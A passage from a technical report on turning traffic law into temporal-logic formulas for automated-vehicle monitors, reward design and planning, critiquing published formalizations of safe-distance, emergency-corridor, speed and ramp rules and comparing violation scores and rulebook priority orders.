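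Researchers in AI and law sensibly answer that a developer doesn't need the full legal meaning of a vague term in a rule, only a driving policy that complies with the rule. Manufacturers, regulators and insurers could agree on such policies as standards, for example a gap of 54 metres. This works less well where a vehicle can err in both directions. Google once capped its cars at 25 mph on roads with a limit of 35 mph, for safety, and Californian police stopped one driving at 24 mph with a long queue behind it.

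Other researchers write exceptions directly into temporal logic. Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, start from the rule that a car must stop before the line at a red light. They then add the case of an emergency vehicle that needs to get past:

$$G\Big(\text{at intersection}\wedge\text{red light}\Rightarrow(\text{line ahead}\wedge\text{stop})\vee(\text{priority vehicle behind}\wedge\text{cross line})\Big)$$

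Manas and Paschke checked this formula, and another exception for a pedestrian on a crossing at a green light, on a few simulated scenarios. Recorded data rarely contain such situations, so they edited some trajectories by hand. In one edited scenario, the ego vehicle stays behind the line and the emergency vehicle runs into it. They count this as a violation, but it satisfies the printed formula, because a car standing at the line meets the condition before "or" whatever is behind it. Although the law requires the car to make way, the formula only permits it.

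The exception also seems too narrow, since an ambulance three metres back would not justify crossing the line. Manas and Paschke define "behind" in the same way as "in front", for which they set a threshold of one metre. The exception is too broad in another respect, because the formula doesn't require the junction to be clear, and they left out the check for a siren or blue light to keep the example short. Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, which they think may be too slow for use on the road.

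Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, accept that no list of exceptions can be complete. They translate junction rules from the British Highway Code into a restricted form of English that a program can execute, and add a condition to the stop-sign rule so that it applies unless "there is an exception for the vehicle". An emergency vehicle has an exception by definition. Any other vehicle can have one if a justification is stated at the time, such as taking a patient to hospital.

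This keeps the list open, but as printed, the rule accepts any justification, including being in a hurry. The prototype also breaks rules more readily when it detects no other road users, but at a junction with a blocked view, a driver should be most careful when no one else is visible. Sartor and Wyner call their approach a proof of concept and leave another part of the system to judge whether a justification is good enough.

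### The purpose disappears

When traffic on a German motorway slows to a crawl, drivers in the left lane must move to the left and all others to the right, so that an ambulance can pass between them. The formula for this rule by Maierhofer and colleagues requires a vehicle in the left lane to be within 10 centimetres of the left boundary of its lane, and other vehicles to be equally close to the right boundary of theirs or within 75 centimetres of a vehicle on that side. It has no term for the ambulance or the width of the gap.

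A car 30 centimetres from the left edge breaks this rule even if it leaves plenty of room. On a road exactly seven metres wide, two lorries, each 2.55 metres wide, can stand side by side with 10 centimetres between each lorry and its edge of the road. Both obey the formula, but the gap between them is 1.7 metres, too narrow for an ambulance. If the road has a hard shoulder and one driver moves onto it to make room, that driver breaks the formula, which allows use of the shoulder only on roads under seven metres wide.

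A developer could write a predicate closer to the rule's purpose, for instance one that requires a free corridor at least three metres wide. But no single vehicle controls its width. If the lorry on the left does not move over, the car on the right would also violate the formula, even though it has done all it could. The published formula avoids this by giving each driver a duty that they can fulfil alone, which is probably better for assigning fault after the event. For training, the corridor's width may be the better measure, because an agent that learns only to keep 10 centimetres from the edge has no reason to make more room when an ambulance needs it.

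### No counterpart to police and courts

The speed limit has no vague terms and few exceptions, so it should be the easiest rule to enforce by program. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two co-authors tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, a sensor recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute. The researchers then asked 52 programmers with no legal training, working separately, to write a program that would count the violations and issue mock tickets.

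The programmers all had the same speeds and limits, but their programs issued anything from no tickets to one ticket for every measurement above the limit. The results differed because the programmers made different assumptions about the law. They had to decide, for example, whether a minute of continuous speeding is one offence or as many offences as there are measurements, and whether a longer violation is more serious.

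The eight-second trace from the first section of this report shows how quickly such choices matter. The car is above the limit at seconds 3, 4 and 7, by 12, 4 and 3 km/h:

| Way of counting | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One per measurement above the limit | 3 |
| One per uninterrupted stretch of speeding | 2 |
| One per measurement more than 5 km/h above | 1 |
| One per measurement more than 15 km/h above | 0 |

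If the sensor measured ten times a second, the first method would issue about thirty tickets for the same driving. A training cost added at every time step likewise grows with the number of steps per second, unless the developer multiplies it by the length of the step.

When people enforce a speed limit, they deal with most of these questions informally. According to a Practical Ethics post, officers usually tolerate a few miles per hour over the limit and detect only a fraction of all speeding. The tolerance is also practical, because in the experiment hills pushed the car over the limit even though its cruise control was set exactly to it. According to the post, legislators may have passed strict speeding laws expecting, or even hoping, that not every breach would be caught. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) go further in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, arguing that inefficiency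 is worth preserving because people judge context better than automated systems and because it protects citizens from perfect enforcement.

Training on a formula is perfect enforcement, because the program penalizes the agent for every violation in every simulated drive. The case against perfect enforcement is weaker for a machine than for a person, however, because an automated car can hold its speed more precisely and so needs less tolerance, and penalizing it does it no injustice. Discretion also lets an officer be lenient with one driver and strict with another, whereas a program, even if biased, applies the same rule to everyone. The better reason to want some discretion is that enforcing the rule is sometimes wrong, such as when a car briefly exceeds the speed limit to get out of an ambulance's way.

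Sartor and Wyner try to keep this function in their system. Cameras detect violations but not the reasons for them. A separate program, the validator, uses the vehicle's report of the situation to decide between a penalty and mitigating circumstances, as a police officer or judge would. Each penalty takes points from the vehicle, and the fewer points it has left, the less likely it is to break another rule. But the validator uses the same rules as the vehicle, so it can recognize only circumstances that someone has already written into them. A person reviewing a real incident could consider others. Training produces far too many simulated violations for people to review them all, but they could review a sample and correct the formula where they disagree with it.

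### Conditions lost when others reuse a formula

A formula can also lose part of the law after its first authors have finished. In the rules of Maierhofer and colleagues, one exception to the ban on passing on the right applies if the vehicle on the left is in a queue, in slow-moving traffic or in congestion, and if the ego vehicle is only slightly faster. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* takes over this rule, R_I2, for training. Its text repeats both conditions, but its printed formula contains only the first:

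$$G\big(\text{left of}(o,e)\wedge\text{faster}(e,o)\Rightarrow\text{congestion}(o)\vee\text{slow traffic}(o)\vee\text{queue}(o)\big)$$

Suppose the left lane is stationary and the ego vehicle drives past it on the right at 100 km/h. This clearly violates the original formula, since the speed difference is five times what the rule allows. The shorter formula permits it, even though any of the waiting cars might pull out to the right. The paper says it simplified the rule because its dataset has no broad lane markings or ramps. That explains why two other exceptions are missing, but not why the speed condition is. The code used for training may still contain the condition, but someone who starts from the printed formula would not have it.

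The original rules have a problem of the same kind. Maierhofer and colleagues print the definition of unnecessary braking as an implication in which, if the vehicle is decelerating, then one of the listed situations holds. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so the printed definition classifies a car that isn't braking as braking unnecessarily. Their program cannot have applied the definition this way, because it classified nearly 95 percent of vehicles as compliant. Replacing the implication with "and" would fix the definition, but an engineer has to notice the problem before copying it. A quick test on a car driving at constant speed would reveal it.

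### What the recorded drivers did

Maierhofer and colleagues also give separate results for each rule on their motorway recordings, most of which come from the highD dataset. The results for the rules that at least one vehicle broke were:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| No illegal passing on the right | 99.17% |
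| Not impeding traffic | 99.79% |
| All evaluated rules | 36.56% |

The recordings contained none of the situations covered by the rules on stopping, on turning and reversing, and on the emergency lane. Every vehicle obeyed these rules, but we learn little about the formulas from that result. The strange emergency-lane cases above could not have appeared in this test.

The safe-distance formula is too lenient for steady following, although the low figure might suggest that it is too strict. A driver at 108 km/h who violates the formula behind an equally fast vehicle is less than 0.4 seconds behind it, which is far closer than the distance at which German fines begin and illegal on any reading of the law.

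The formula is stricter for a driver who is catching up. A car at 108 km/h behind a lorry at 80 km/h needs a gap of 30.5 metres, slightly more than the 27 metres at which fines begin. Many drivers briefly come closer than this before they change lanes to overtake. The formula does not account for the coming lane change, and a vehicle fails if it is too close for even a moment. The published percentage does not separate these drivers from tailgaters. An analyst with the recordings could separate them by sorting the violations by closing speed and duration.

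The speed figure has a similar ambiguity. The rule sets the limit for lorries at 80 km/h and allows no tolerance, so a lorry at 82 km/h violates it just as a car at 160 km/h in a 120 km/h zone does. The results do not show how many of the 22 percent were lorries slightly above their limit.

Hardly any vehicle broke two rules, since the shares that broke each rule add up to about 65 percent and about 63 percent of vehicles broke at least one. If speeding and following too closely were independent, about 8 percent would have done both. The overlap is probably small because drivers close behind another vehicle can't go faster than the traffic, while those who speed have a free road. The violations seem to depend more on the surrounding traffic than on a reckless group who ignore every rule. Each recording covers only several seconds, so the share of drivers who obeyed every rule over a whole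 journey would probably be much smaller than 36.56 percent.

Human driving is therefore a poor standard of legality for training, since an agent that imitated these drivers would learn to follow too closely. But training on the formulas would make an agent drive differently from most of the traffic around it, which can cause other problems, such as vehicles cutting into the gap. Maierhofer and colleagues expect little effect on traffic flow, because automated vehicles react faster and can obey the rules at short distances. That is plausible with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, but much less so if a developer chooses the 54-metre distance from the rule of thumb.

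### Exact data and open thresholds

One reply to the complaint about vagueness comes from Maierhofer and colleagues, who point out that an automated vehicle records exact data, which courts often lack. Such data can settle doubts about facts, such as whether the gap was 20 metres or 30. But the 52 programmers had exact speeds and limits and still disagreed about what should count as an offence. Better data can't settle that, or whether a reason for braking was compelling.

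A second reply is that lawyers can review the concretized rule. They would notice the missing reasons for braking, since the text states that all other braking is unnecessary. But they would miss the 10 centimetres of the emergency-lane rule and the missing speed condition in R_I2, which appear only in the parameters and the formula. The review therefore has to include the parameter values, and it works best with short example scenes. A lawyer who can't read the formula can still say whether the drivers of the two lorries with 1.7 metres between them have done their duty, and an engineer can compare that answer with the monitor's output.

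The most convincing reply is that an explicit threshold can be contested. Anyone who reads the parameter table can object to a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and calculate what a different value would require, whereas a human driver's idea of a safe distance is hidden until there is an accident. In their survey, Manas and colleagues likewise say that any threshold introduced during translation should be legally defensible. This advantage exists only if the developer publishes the values it actually uses and the reason for each, and if someone outside the company has the power to demand a change.

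## Monitoring a rule and measuring how badly it is broken

The safe-distance rule R_G1 is a good first example of how to build a monitor because whether a short gap breaks the rule depends on what another driver did up to three seconds earlier.

### A monitor for the safe-distance rule

Three of the conditions in R_G1 depend only on the current state: whether the other vehicle is in the same lane, whether it is in front, and whether the gap is large enough. The grace period after a cut-in depends on the past, but a monitor can track it without storing the last three seconds of traffic. For each nearby vehicle, it only needs to store whether that vehicle was cutting in one step ago and how many steps have passed since its last cut-in began.

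Suppose the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, so that three seconds are 30 steps. For each vehicle $o$ it keeps a counter $n_o$:

$$n_o(t)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } o \text{ is cutting in at step } t \text{ but was not at step } t-1\\ \min\big(n_o(t-1)+1,\ 31\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The interval in the formula includes both endpoints, so the ego vehicle has its grace period while the counter is between 0 and 30. At 31 the duty applies, and the counter stops because the time since the cut-in began no longer matters. The counter is also 31 for a vehicle that has never cut in.

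In the following trace, both vehicles drive at 30 m/s and the ego vehicle does not react to the cut-in. The required gap is 11.1 metres.

| Time (s) | Counter | Gap (m) | Output for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 31 | 6.0 | no breach, other vehicle still in the next lane |
| 10.0 | 0 | 6.0 | no breach, grace period begins |
| 11.5 | 15 | 6.0 | no breach |
| 13.0 | 30 | 6.0 | no breach, last step of the grace period |
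| 13.1 | 31 | 6.0 | breach |

The monitor can decide each step immediately. It can also report at 13.1 seconds that the whole formula is violated, but it can't report that the formula is satisfied until the trace ends, because "always" covers every remaining step.

The counter needs a starting value for a vehicle that is already halfway across the line when the sensors first detect it. Under the usual reading of "in the previous state", a condition on the previous state is false at the first state of a trace, so the monitor detects no start of a cut-in and the ego vehicle gets no grace period. If the developer instead assumes that the vehicle was not cutting in before it appeared, the ego vehicle gets the full three seconds. This choice can affect many verdicts in the recordings of Maierhofer and colleagues, because each recording lasts only several seconds. It also matters on the road, because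 a tracking system may lose a vehicle behind a lorry and then treat it as a new one.

Planners have a similar problem. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* uses a version of R_G1 with a window of ten 0.2-second steps, so its grace period is two seconds instead of three. Running the same formula with 0.1-second steps would halve it to one second. The paper's past operators also only cover states from the start of the planned trajectory, and the planner makes a new plan after every step. Read literally, this removes the grace period for any cut-in that began before the current plan. The program may well pass earlier states to the formula, but an engineer who reuses it should check whether it does.

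### Why the agent needs the counter too

The agent's state should include the counter, just as it should include the time since a speed limit dropped. At 11.5 and 13.1 seconds in the table, all relative positions and speeds are the same, but only the second moment has a cost. Without the counter, the learning algorithm estimates an average cost for both. If two thirds of the short gaps in training fall within a grace period, that estimate will be about a third of the cost at 13.1 seconds. The agent will then brake too much for a car that has just cut in and too little for a gap that has been short for a long time.

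If the agent observes the counter, it can learn to slow down gently over three seconds and to brake harder when only one second is left. An agent that observes the four closest vehicles needs four counters, which can be divided by 31 to lie between 0 and 1, like other inputs to a neural network. If the observation lists vehicles by distance, each counter has to move with its vehicle when the order changes, or the agent will associate the grace period with the wrong vehicle. The observation should also include four yes-or-no values for whether each vehicle was cutting in one step ago, because the next value of each counter depends on them.

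The brute-force alternative is to put the whole history into the state. Halder, Homburger and colleagues (2025) do this in *Trajectory Planning with Signal Temporal Logic Costs using Deterministic Path Integral* to treat a formula over the entire trajectory as an ordinary final cost. On a one-minute drive with ten steps per second and five numbers per step, the state would grow to about 3,000 numbers. This causes little trouble in their planner, which only samples steering and acceleration commands and simulates the result, but a learning agent would have to learn which of the numbers matter.

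### Rules that look ahead

Some rules can't be decided at the moment when the agent acts. R_I5, from the same motorway set as R_G1, forbids the ego vehicle to move into the rightmost lane when a vehicle ahead is about to enter from the access ramp:

$$G\Big(\text{on carriageway}(e)\wedge\text{in front}(e,o)\wedge\text{on ramp}(o)\wedge F\big(\text{on carriageway}(o)\big)\Rightarrow\neg\big(\neg\,\text{right lane}(e)\wedge F(\text{right lane}(e))\big)\Big)$$

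Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane at second 0 and a lorry is on the ramp ahead. The ego vehicle moves right at second 2, and the lorry enters at second 6. The monitor cannot report a violation until second 6. If the lorry stops on the ramp instead, the verdict remains undecided until the end of the trace, because neither "eventually" has a time limit and the lorry could still enter.

The missing time limits also make the formula far too strict on a long drive. Suppose the ego vehicle stays in the middle lane, lets the lorry in, and moves back to the right five minutes later on an empty road. Both "eventually" conditions were then true at second 0, so the ego vehicle has broken the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues tested R_I5 only on a short constructed scenario with a ramp, so they would probably not have noticed this. An agent trained on half-hour drives might learn never to return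 to the right lane after passing a busy ramp.

A developer can repair the formula by checking it at the moment of the lane change and looking ahead only a few seconds, here five:

$$G\big(\text{enters right lane}(e)\wedge\text{in front}(e,o)\wedge\text{on ramp}(o)\Rightarrow\neg F_{[0,5]}\,\text{on carriageway}(o)\big)$$

The monitor now reaches a verdict within five seconds of each lane change. Until then, both the monitor and the agent have to store the pending lane change.

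The penalty still comes four seconds after the action that caused it. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, it counts about 67 percent as much as an immediate one. The ego vehicle can also avoid the penalty by driving alongside the lorry so that the lorry can't enter, which is worse than the behaviour the rule is meant to prevent. A developer could apply the penalty at the moment of the lane change, in proportion to the predicted probability that the lorry will enter. If the predicted probability is 80 percent, the agent receives 80 percent of the full penalty, even if it later blocks the lorry. This seems better for training, provided the predictor is reasonably accurate. It makes no sense for judging a finished drive, because the monitor can check whether the lorry entered.

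### Once, at every step, or at the end

Even when a monitor detects a violation immediately, the developer has to decide when to penalize the agent for it. Suppose an agent follows too closely from second 13 to second 18 of a one-minute drive.

| Time of the charge | Total | Gain from ending the breach one second earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Once, when the breach begins | 1 | 0 |
| At every violating step, times the step length | 5 | 1 |
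| Once, at the end of the drive | 1 | 0 |

A single penalty at the start of a breach gives the agent a reason to avoid the breach but no reason to end it. If the developer applies the penalty again whenever a new breach begins, an agent whose gap varies slightly around the safe distance may be penalized ten times, while one that tailgates continuously is penalized once. If the developer penalizes only the first breach of the drive, later breaches carry no penalty, and the state must also record whether the agent has already been penalized.

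Penalising every time step that violates the rule avoids these problems and suits rules about a continuing state, such as distance, speed and lane position, but it works badly for rules about a single act. For example, if "passing the line" is true while any part of the car is over it, a 4.5-metre car that ignores a stop sign is penalised for 0.9 seconds at 5 m/s but only 0.3 seconds at 15 m/s, so the faster driver receives a third of the penalty. A single penalty is better here, perhaps multiplied by the speed at the line.

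Applying the cost at the end suits a planner. Halder and colleagues simulate many complete trajectories and compare one score for each, so it doesn't matter which step the cost belongs to. In training, however, the agent has to connect the cost with what it did 47 seconds earlier, at second 13. With the same discount factor as before, the cost counts less than one percent as much at that point as an immediate one would.

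### Building the memory automatically

A developer with fifty rules may not want to design a counter for each. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes a method that derives this memory from each rule's formula. A reward machine is a program that runs alongside the simulator, tracks the agent's progress on its task, and outputs the reward at each step.

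The method first translates the formula into a timed automaton, a diagram of locations with a clock that can be reset. An "and" in the formula can split the automaton into copies, each with its own clock, and all copies must succeed. For an "or", the agent chooses the branch as an extra action. The automaton stores a list of the copies, with the clock reading of each and a weight for each location. The weights add up to one. The agent receives this list as part of its observation, which gives it the memory it needs. The reward at each step is proportional to the weight in locations that count as success.

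In the worked example, an agent must reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and, whenever it leaves after that, return within one unit of time. The machine treats positions near the edge as uncertain, so when the agent is at 3.1, just inside the region, it counts as outside with weight 0.4. Half of that weight stays with the standing rule. The other half, 0.2, goes into a new entry for the duty to return, with a clock that starts at zero. At the next observation the agent is exactly on the edge, so half of the entry counts as having returned. Then the agent is well inside, but the entry's clock reads 1.2, so the remaining 0.1 has missed its deadline and will never earn reward again. The rewards over the four steps are 0.1, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.09, out of a maximum of 0.1 per step.

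The method's grammar contains only future operators, while R_G1 refers to the past, so a developer would have to rewrite the rule or keep the counter by hand. The list can also become long. If a rule requires a speeding car to be back within the limit in three seconds, each step above the limit opens a new entry. At ten steps per second, one short episode of speeding creates about 30 entries. Bozkurt and colleagues limit the list to 50 entries in their experiments and discard new ones when it is full, which lowers the agent's reward. A hand-written monitor for this rule needs only the oldest open entry, because slowing down to the limit fulfils all open entries at once.

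The way the machine divides the weight causes a less obvious problem. If the position is certain, each step outside the region halves the weight that remains with the standing rule, so only about 0.1 percent is left after ten steps. If the agent then returns in time, all the other weight stays in a location that gives reward forever, and any later breach puts at most 0.1 percent of the reward at risk. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum possible return satisfies the formula with probability 1, but a policy can break the rule later in the drive and still fall only slightly short of that maximum.

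The tests used five simulated control tasks, none involving driving, with a cart that balances a pole, several robot arms and a robotic hand. In the harder version, the formula required the agent to visit one side, then the other, return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, and never go too far out. Agents with a reward machine learned to satisfy it in all or nearly all runs within 400,000 training steps. The comparison agents received the formula's robustness as their reward. Some also observed up to 500 past values, and others had a neural network with its own memory. All the comparison agents did much worse once the task included the time limit.

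This is good evidence that an agent benefits from explicit memory. It doesn't show that the automatic construction beats a hand-written counter, because no agent in the comparison used such a counter. The comparison agents also differed in both memory and reward, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. For a small set of traffic rules, hand-written counters are simpler and easier to check.

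### How robustness grades a violation

To grade breaches, developers usually start from robustness, which Halder and colleagues define for simple statements and then for each way of combining them. Write $\rho(A)$ for the robustness of a formula $A$:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed at most $v_{\max}$ | $v_{\max}-v(t)$ |
| not $A$ | $-\rho(A)$ |
| $A$ and $B$ | the smaller of $\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$ |
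| $A$ or $B$ | the larger of $\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$ |
| $A$ implies $B$ | the larger of $-\rho(A)$ and $\rho(B)$ |
| always $A$ | the smallest value of $\rho(A)$ in the time window |
| eventually $A$ | the largest value of $\rho(A)$ in the time window |

The score for "and" should be the smaller of the two parts' scores, because both parts must hold. Bozkurt and colleagues print the larger, which must be a mistake, because a car that breaks one rule by 5 and keeps another by 10 would then score +10, as if it had kept both.

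Halder and colleagues describe two ways to turn robustness into a cost. The developer can set the cost to $-\rho$, so that a larger safety margin always lowers it, or to $\max(0,-\rho)$, which is zero whenever the agent keeps the rule. For a speed limit, the first version would reward the agent for driving at 60 km/h instead of 95 km/h where the limit is 100 km/h. A traffic rule should normally use the second version, because a driver who keeps to the limit has done everything the law requires.

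### Metres against kilometres per hour

The definitions compare numbers without regard to their units, so changing a unit can change which violation determines the score, even when the driving is the same. Suppose a formula requires the ego vehicle to keep both the speed limit and the safe distance, and the vehicle is 10 km/h too fast and 3 metres too close. With speeds in km/h, the two values are −10 and −3, so the speed determines the score, but with speeds in m/s they are −2.8 and −3, so the distance determines it.

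An implication can produce stranger results, as R_G1 shows. Leave out lanes and cut-ins, so that the rule becomes "if the other vehicle is in front, the gap is safe". A natural margin for "in front" is the gap $g$ itself, since the other vehicle stops being in front when the gap reaches zero. The robustness is then the larger of $-g$ and $g-d_{\text{safe}}$. With a safe distance of 11.1 metres:

| Gap (m) | Violation score from robustness | Share of the safe distance that is missing |
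|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| 5.55 | 5.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.91 |

A car one metre behind another gets a lower violation score than a car eight metres behind. The rule is an implication that is true if the gap is safe or the other vehicle is no longer in front, and at one metre the ego vehicle is very close to meeting the second condition. An agent trained on this score would have an incentive to close a gap that is already less than half the safe distance.

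The remedy is to treat the rule's conditions as true or false and measure the degree of violation only for the duty, as in the last column of the table. That column divides the shortfall in the gap by the safe distance. The result has no unit, so a developer can compare it with a speed excess divided by the speed limit. The developer must still decide how to weigh the two, since the law doesn't imply that driving 10 percent too fast is as bad as leaving a gap 10 percent too short.

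*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* has twelve rules, with predicates that measure distances, speeds, accelerations and other quantities. Because these quantities have different ranges, the paper sets an upper bound on each rule's cost by hand, and it leaves automatic scaling to future work. The planner also ranks the rules, so it never adds metres from one rule to kilometres per hour from another, but any single rule that combines several quantities still mixes units.

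### A minute at 5 km/h over the limit, or two seconds at 25

Even with a single quantity, robustness depends only on the worst moment. Suppose car A exceeds the limit by 5 km/h for 60 seconds, and car B exceeds it by 25 km/h for 2 seconds.

| Violation score | Car A | Car B | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest excess (robustness) | 5 | 25 | B |
| Duration in seconds | 60 | 2 | A |
| Excess times duration | 300 | 50 | A |
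| Squared excess times duration | 1,500 | 1,250 | A |
| Cubed excess times duration | 7,500 | 31,250 | B |

Excess speed times duration is the extra distance a car covers by speeding, which is 83 metres for car A and 14 metres for car B. This makes it a fair measure of the advantage the driver gained but a poor measure of danger, because the energy in a crash rises with the square of the speed. If the developer raises the excess to a power before adding it up over time, car B gets a worse score than car A at any power above about 2.1.

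The choice should depend on the rule's purpose. Testing a score on pairs like this one is also useful, as is asking a traffic lawyer or a police officer which drive is worse before looking at the scores.

Robustness would give car B the same score of 25 if it drove at that speed for the whole minute, or if it spent the rest of the drive at 20 km/h over the limit. In training, a developer can apply this score step by step by storing the largest excess so far and penalizing only increases. The penalties then add up to exactly the robustness score. But once the agent has driven 25 km/h over the limit for a moment, it can do so again for any length of time without further penalty.

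The same defect affects planning. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* describes a car that leaves its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. One trajectory returns to the lane afterwards and another stays outside, but robustness rates them equally because both reach the same greatest distance from the lane. The paper also compares 21 hand-drawn trajectories that start partway through such a manoeuvre. Robustness gave the same value to all 11 that steer back towards the lane, so it would not have led the planner to prefer the one that returns soonest.

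Measuring only how long a rule is broken doesn't help. In a simulated junction where the ego vehicle had to make way for an ambulance, a planner with a purely time-based score drove off the road and did not come back.

### Scores that include duration and severity

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving agents, defines a separate violation score for each of 19 driving objectives. It bases these scores on robustness, with changes where robustness doesn't work.

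For the clearance to other vehicles, their default score is the largest shortfall along the trajectory, with the sum of all shortfalls as an option. Suppose one car comes 1.5 metres too close to another vehicle for a single step, while a second car stays 0.2 metres too close for 20 steps. The first car does worse on the largest shortfall (1.5 metres against 0.2), but the second does worse on the sum (4.0 against 1.5). Chang and colleagues point out that the choice of score can change which trajectory ranks higher in an evaluation.

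Chang and colleagues score leaving the road by adding the area of the car that lies outside the road to the square of the distance between the car and the road. The area alone stops growing once the whole car is outside, so a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide would score 8.1 whether it stood just beside the road or far out in a field. With the squared distance added, it scores 12.1 at two metres from the road and 108.1 at ten metres. Both terms are in square metres, so adding them is at least consistent. The distance term lets an agent in training lower its cost by driving back towards the road, even before the first wheel reaches it.

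Collisions need another score, because their duration is a poor measure of how serious they are. *ScenicRules* scores a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist as the kinetic energy the ego vehicle loses plus the kinetic energy the other person gains. Chang and colleagues report that their rules, together with a ranking of them, agree well with human preferences between trajectories. That supports the set as a whole, but such a test could easily miss a wrong score for one rule.

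A more general remedy is to build duration into robustness itself. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* does this for each predicate. If a violation exists at step $k$ and continues for another $T$ steps, its score at step $k$ is

$$\max_{0\le\tau\le T}\Big(w\,\frac{\tau}{K}+|p(k+\tau)|\Big)$$

where $|p|$ is the size of the violation, $K$ is the number of steps in the plan and $w$ is a weight. The score of an "always" rule is the worst value over all steps. For a constant violation, this is simply its size plus $w$ times the fraction of the plan that it lasts.

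Over a one-minute trace, car A scores $5+w$ and car B scores about $25+w/30$, so car A is the worse of the two only if $w$ is above about 21 km/h. The developer therefore has to decide openly how much duration matters, a decision that stays hidden in robustness.

The paper's experiments used $w=15$ for every predicate and plans of 15 steps of 0.2 seconds each, so each additional step of violation adds 1 to the score. Another 0.2 seconds outside the lane therefore adds as much to the score as being another metre outside it, and another 0.2 seconds of speeding adds as much as another 1 m/s, if the speeds are in that unit. One weight seems unlikely to be right for both. The paper says that $w$ is easy to tune because only the range of each predicate matters, but this means tuning it separately for each predicate.

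The new score separated the hand-drawn trajectories well, increasing the average planning time per step only from 355 to 377 milliseconds. But it counts only the worst stretch of violation, so a car that speeds ten times for two seconds each scores the same as a car that does it once. A sum over violating steps is therefore probably better for training.

Two older kinds of score, which average the violation over time, also separated the trajectories. The paper's objection is that they average across combined rules as well. If one rule is missed by 100 and another is met by only 0.1, such a score can be −50, which understates the violation by half. A developer can avoid this by averaging only over time and using the smaller value for "and". But averaging over time still makes the same offence look smaller in a longer, otherwise uneventful drive. Car B's two seconds of speeding give an average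 excess of 0.83 km/h over one minute but only 0.083 km/h over ten minutes.

### Scores from predicted motion

All of these scores measure the present state or add up past states in the trace. But two cars in the same position can be in different situations. Suppose both are half a metre inside a solid line, and one drives parallel to it while the other drifts towards it at 0.5 m/s. A score based on position gives both a margin of 0.5 metres. If the monitor instead predicts their motion over the next two seconds and uses the smallest margin, the first car still has 0.5 metres, while the second car's margin falls to −0.5 metres.

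*ScenicRules* uses simple predictions of this kind. It calculates the time to collision with another vehicle by assuming that both vehicles keep their current velocity, and it assumes that pedestrians and cyclists stop suddenly. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* also cites work on "model predictive robustness", in which a motion model helps determine the robustness of each predicate.

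Prediction gives a learning agent an earlier warning, so it can correct its course before it breaks the rule. Prediction also allows grading of predicates that have no natural margin. "Cutting in" is either true or false at a given moment, but a car may be more or less likely to start cutting in within the next two seconds.

However, a predictive score can be negative even if no violation ever happens. The drifting car in the example may steer back in time and never cross the line. Such false alarms are acceptable in planning or training, where some excess caution is tolerable, but not in monitoring a finished drive, because the driver would be blamed for something that did not happen. The score also changes whenever engineers replace the prediction model, even if the formula and the trace remain the same. Two test results are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same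 version of the model, and developers who publish such scores should state the version.

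## Putting the rules in order of priority

If a vehicle can't keep all of its rules, the developer has to decide which ones it should break, and scoring each violation is not enough to settle this. For example, the vehicle may have to either cross a lane line by half a metre or pass a parked van with half a metre too little clearance. Adding the two scores treats these violations as equally bad, and weighting them requires a weight that somebody can defend. Ranking the rules avoids both problems. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed the most general form of ranking, the rulebook, which they used for nuTonomy's self-driving cars.

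### Comparing two trajectories

A rulebook consists of a finite set of rules and a priority relation between them. Each rule assigns a violation score to a complete trajectory, which includes the movements of all other road users. One rule can rank above another, the two can rank equally, or the rulebook can leave them unranked relative to each other.

Write $r(x)$ for the score of trajectory $x$ on rule $r$, and $r' > r$ if rule $r'$ has higher priority. Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as trajectory $y$, written $x \lesssim y$, if

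$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more than $y$ does, there is a more important rule that $x$ breaks less. If this holds for $x$ against $y$ but not for $y$ against $x$, then $x$ is strictly better. If it holds both ways, the two are equally good. Censi and colleagues prove that this happens only when both trajectories have the same score on every rule. If it holds neither way, the rulebook does not rank them.

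When each rule has its own rank in a single list, this definition gives the lexicographic order. The planner compares the scores on the most important rule first, and a lower rule matters only if all the higher ones tie.

No trajectory is forbidden, so the planner can still look for the least bad option when all of them are bad. By contrast, the constrained learning problem from the first section has no solution when no policy can meet the budgets.

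The notation is easy to misread. "Greater" means more important when comparing rules, but "smaller" means better when comparing trajectories. Arrows point from the lower rule to the higher one in the diagrams of Censi and colleagues, and the opposite way in those of Chang and colleagues. An engineer who copies a diagram should check it on a pair whose order is obvious, such as a collision and a hard stop.

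### An obstacle in the lane

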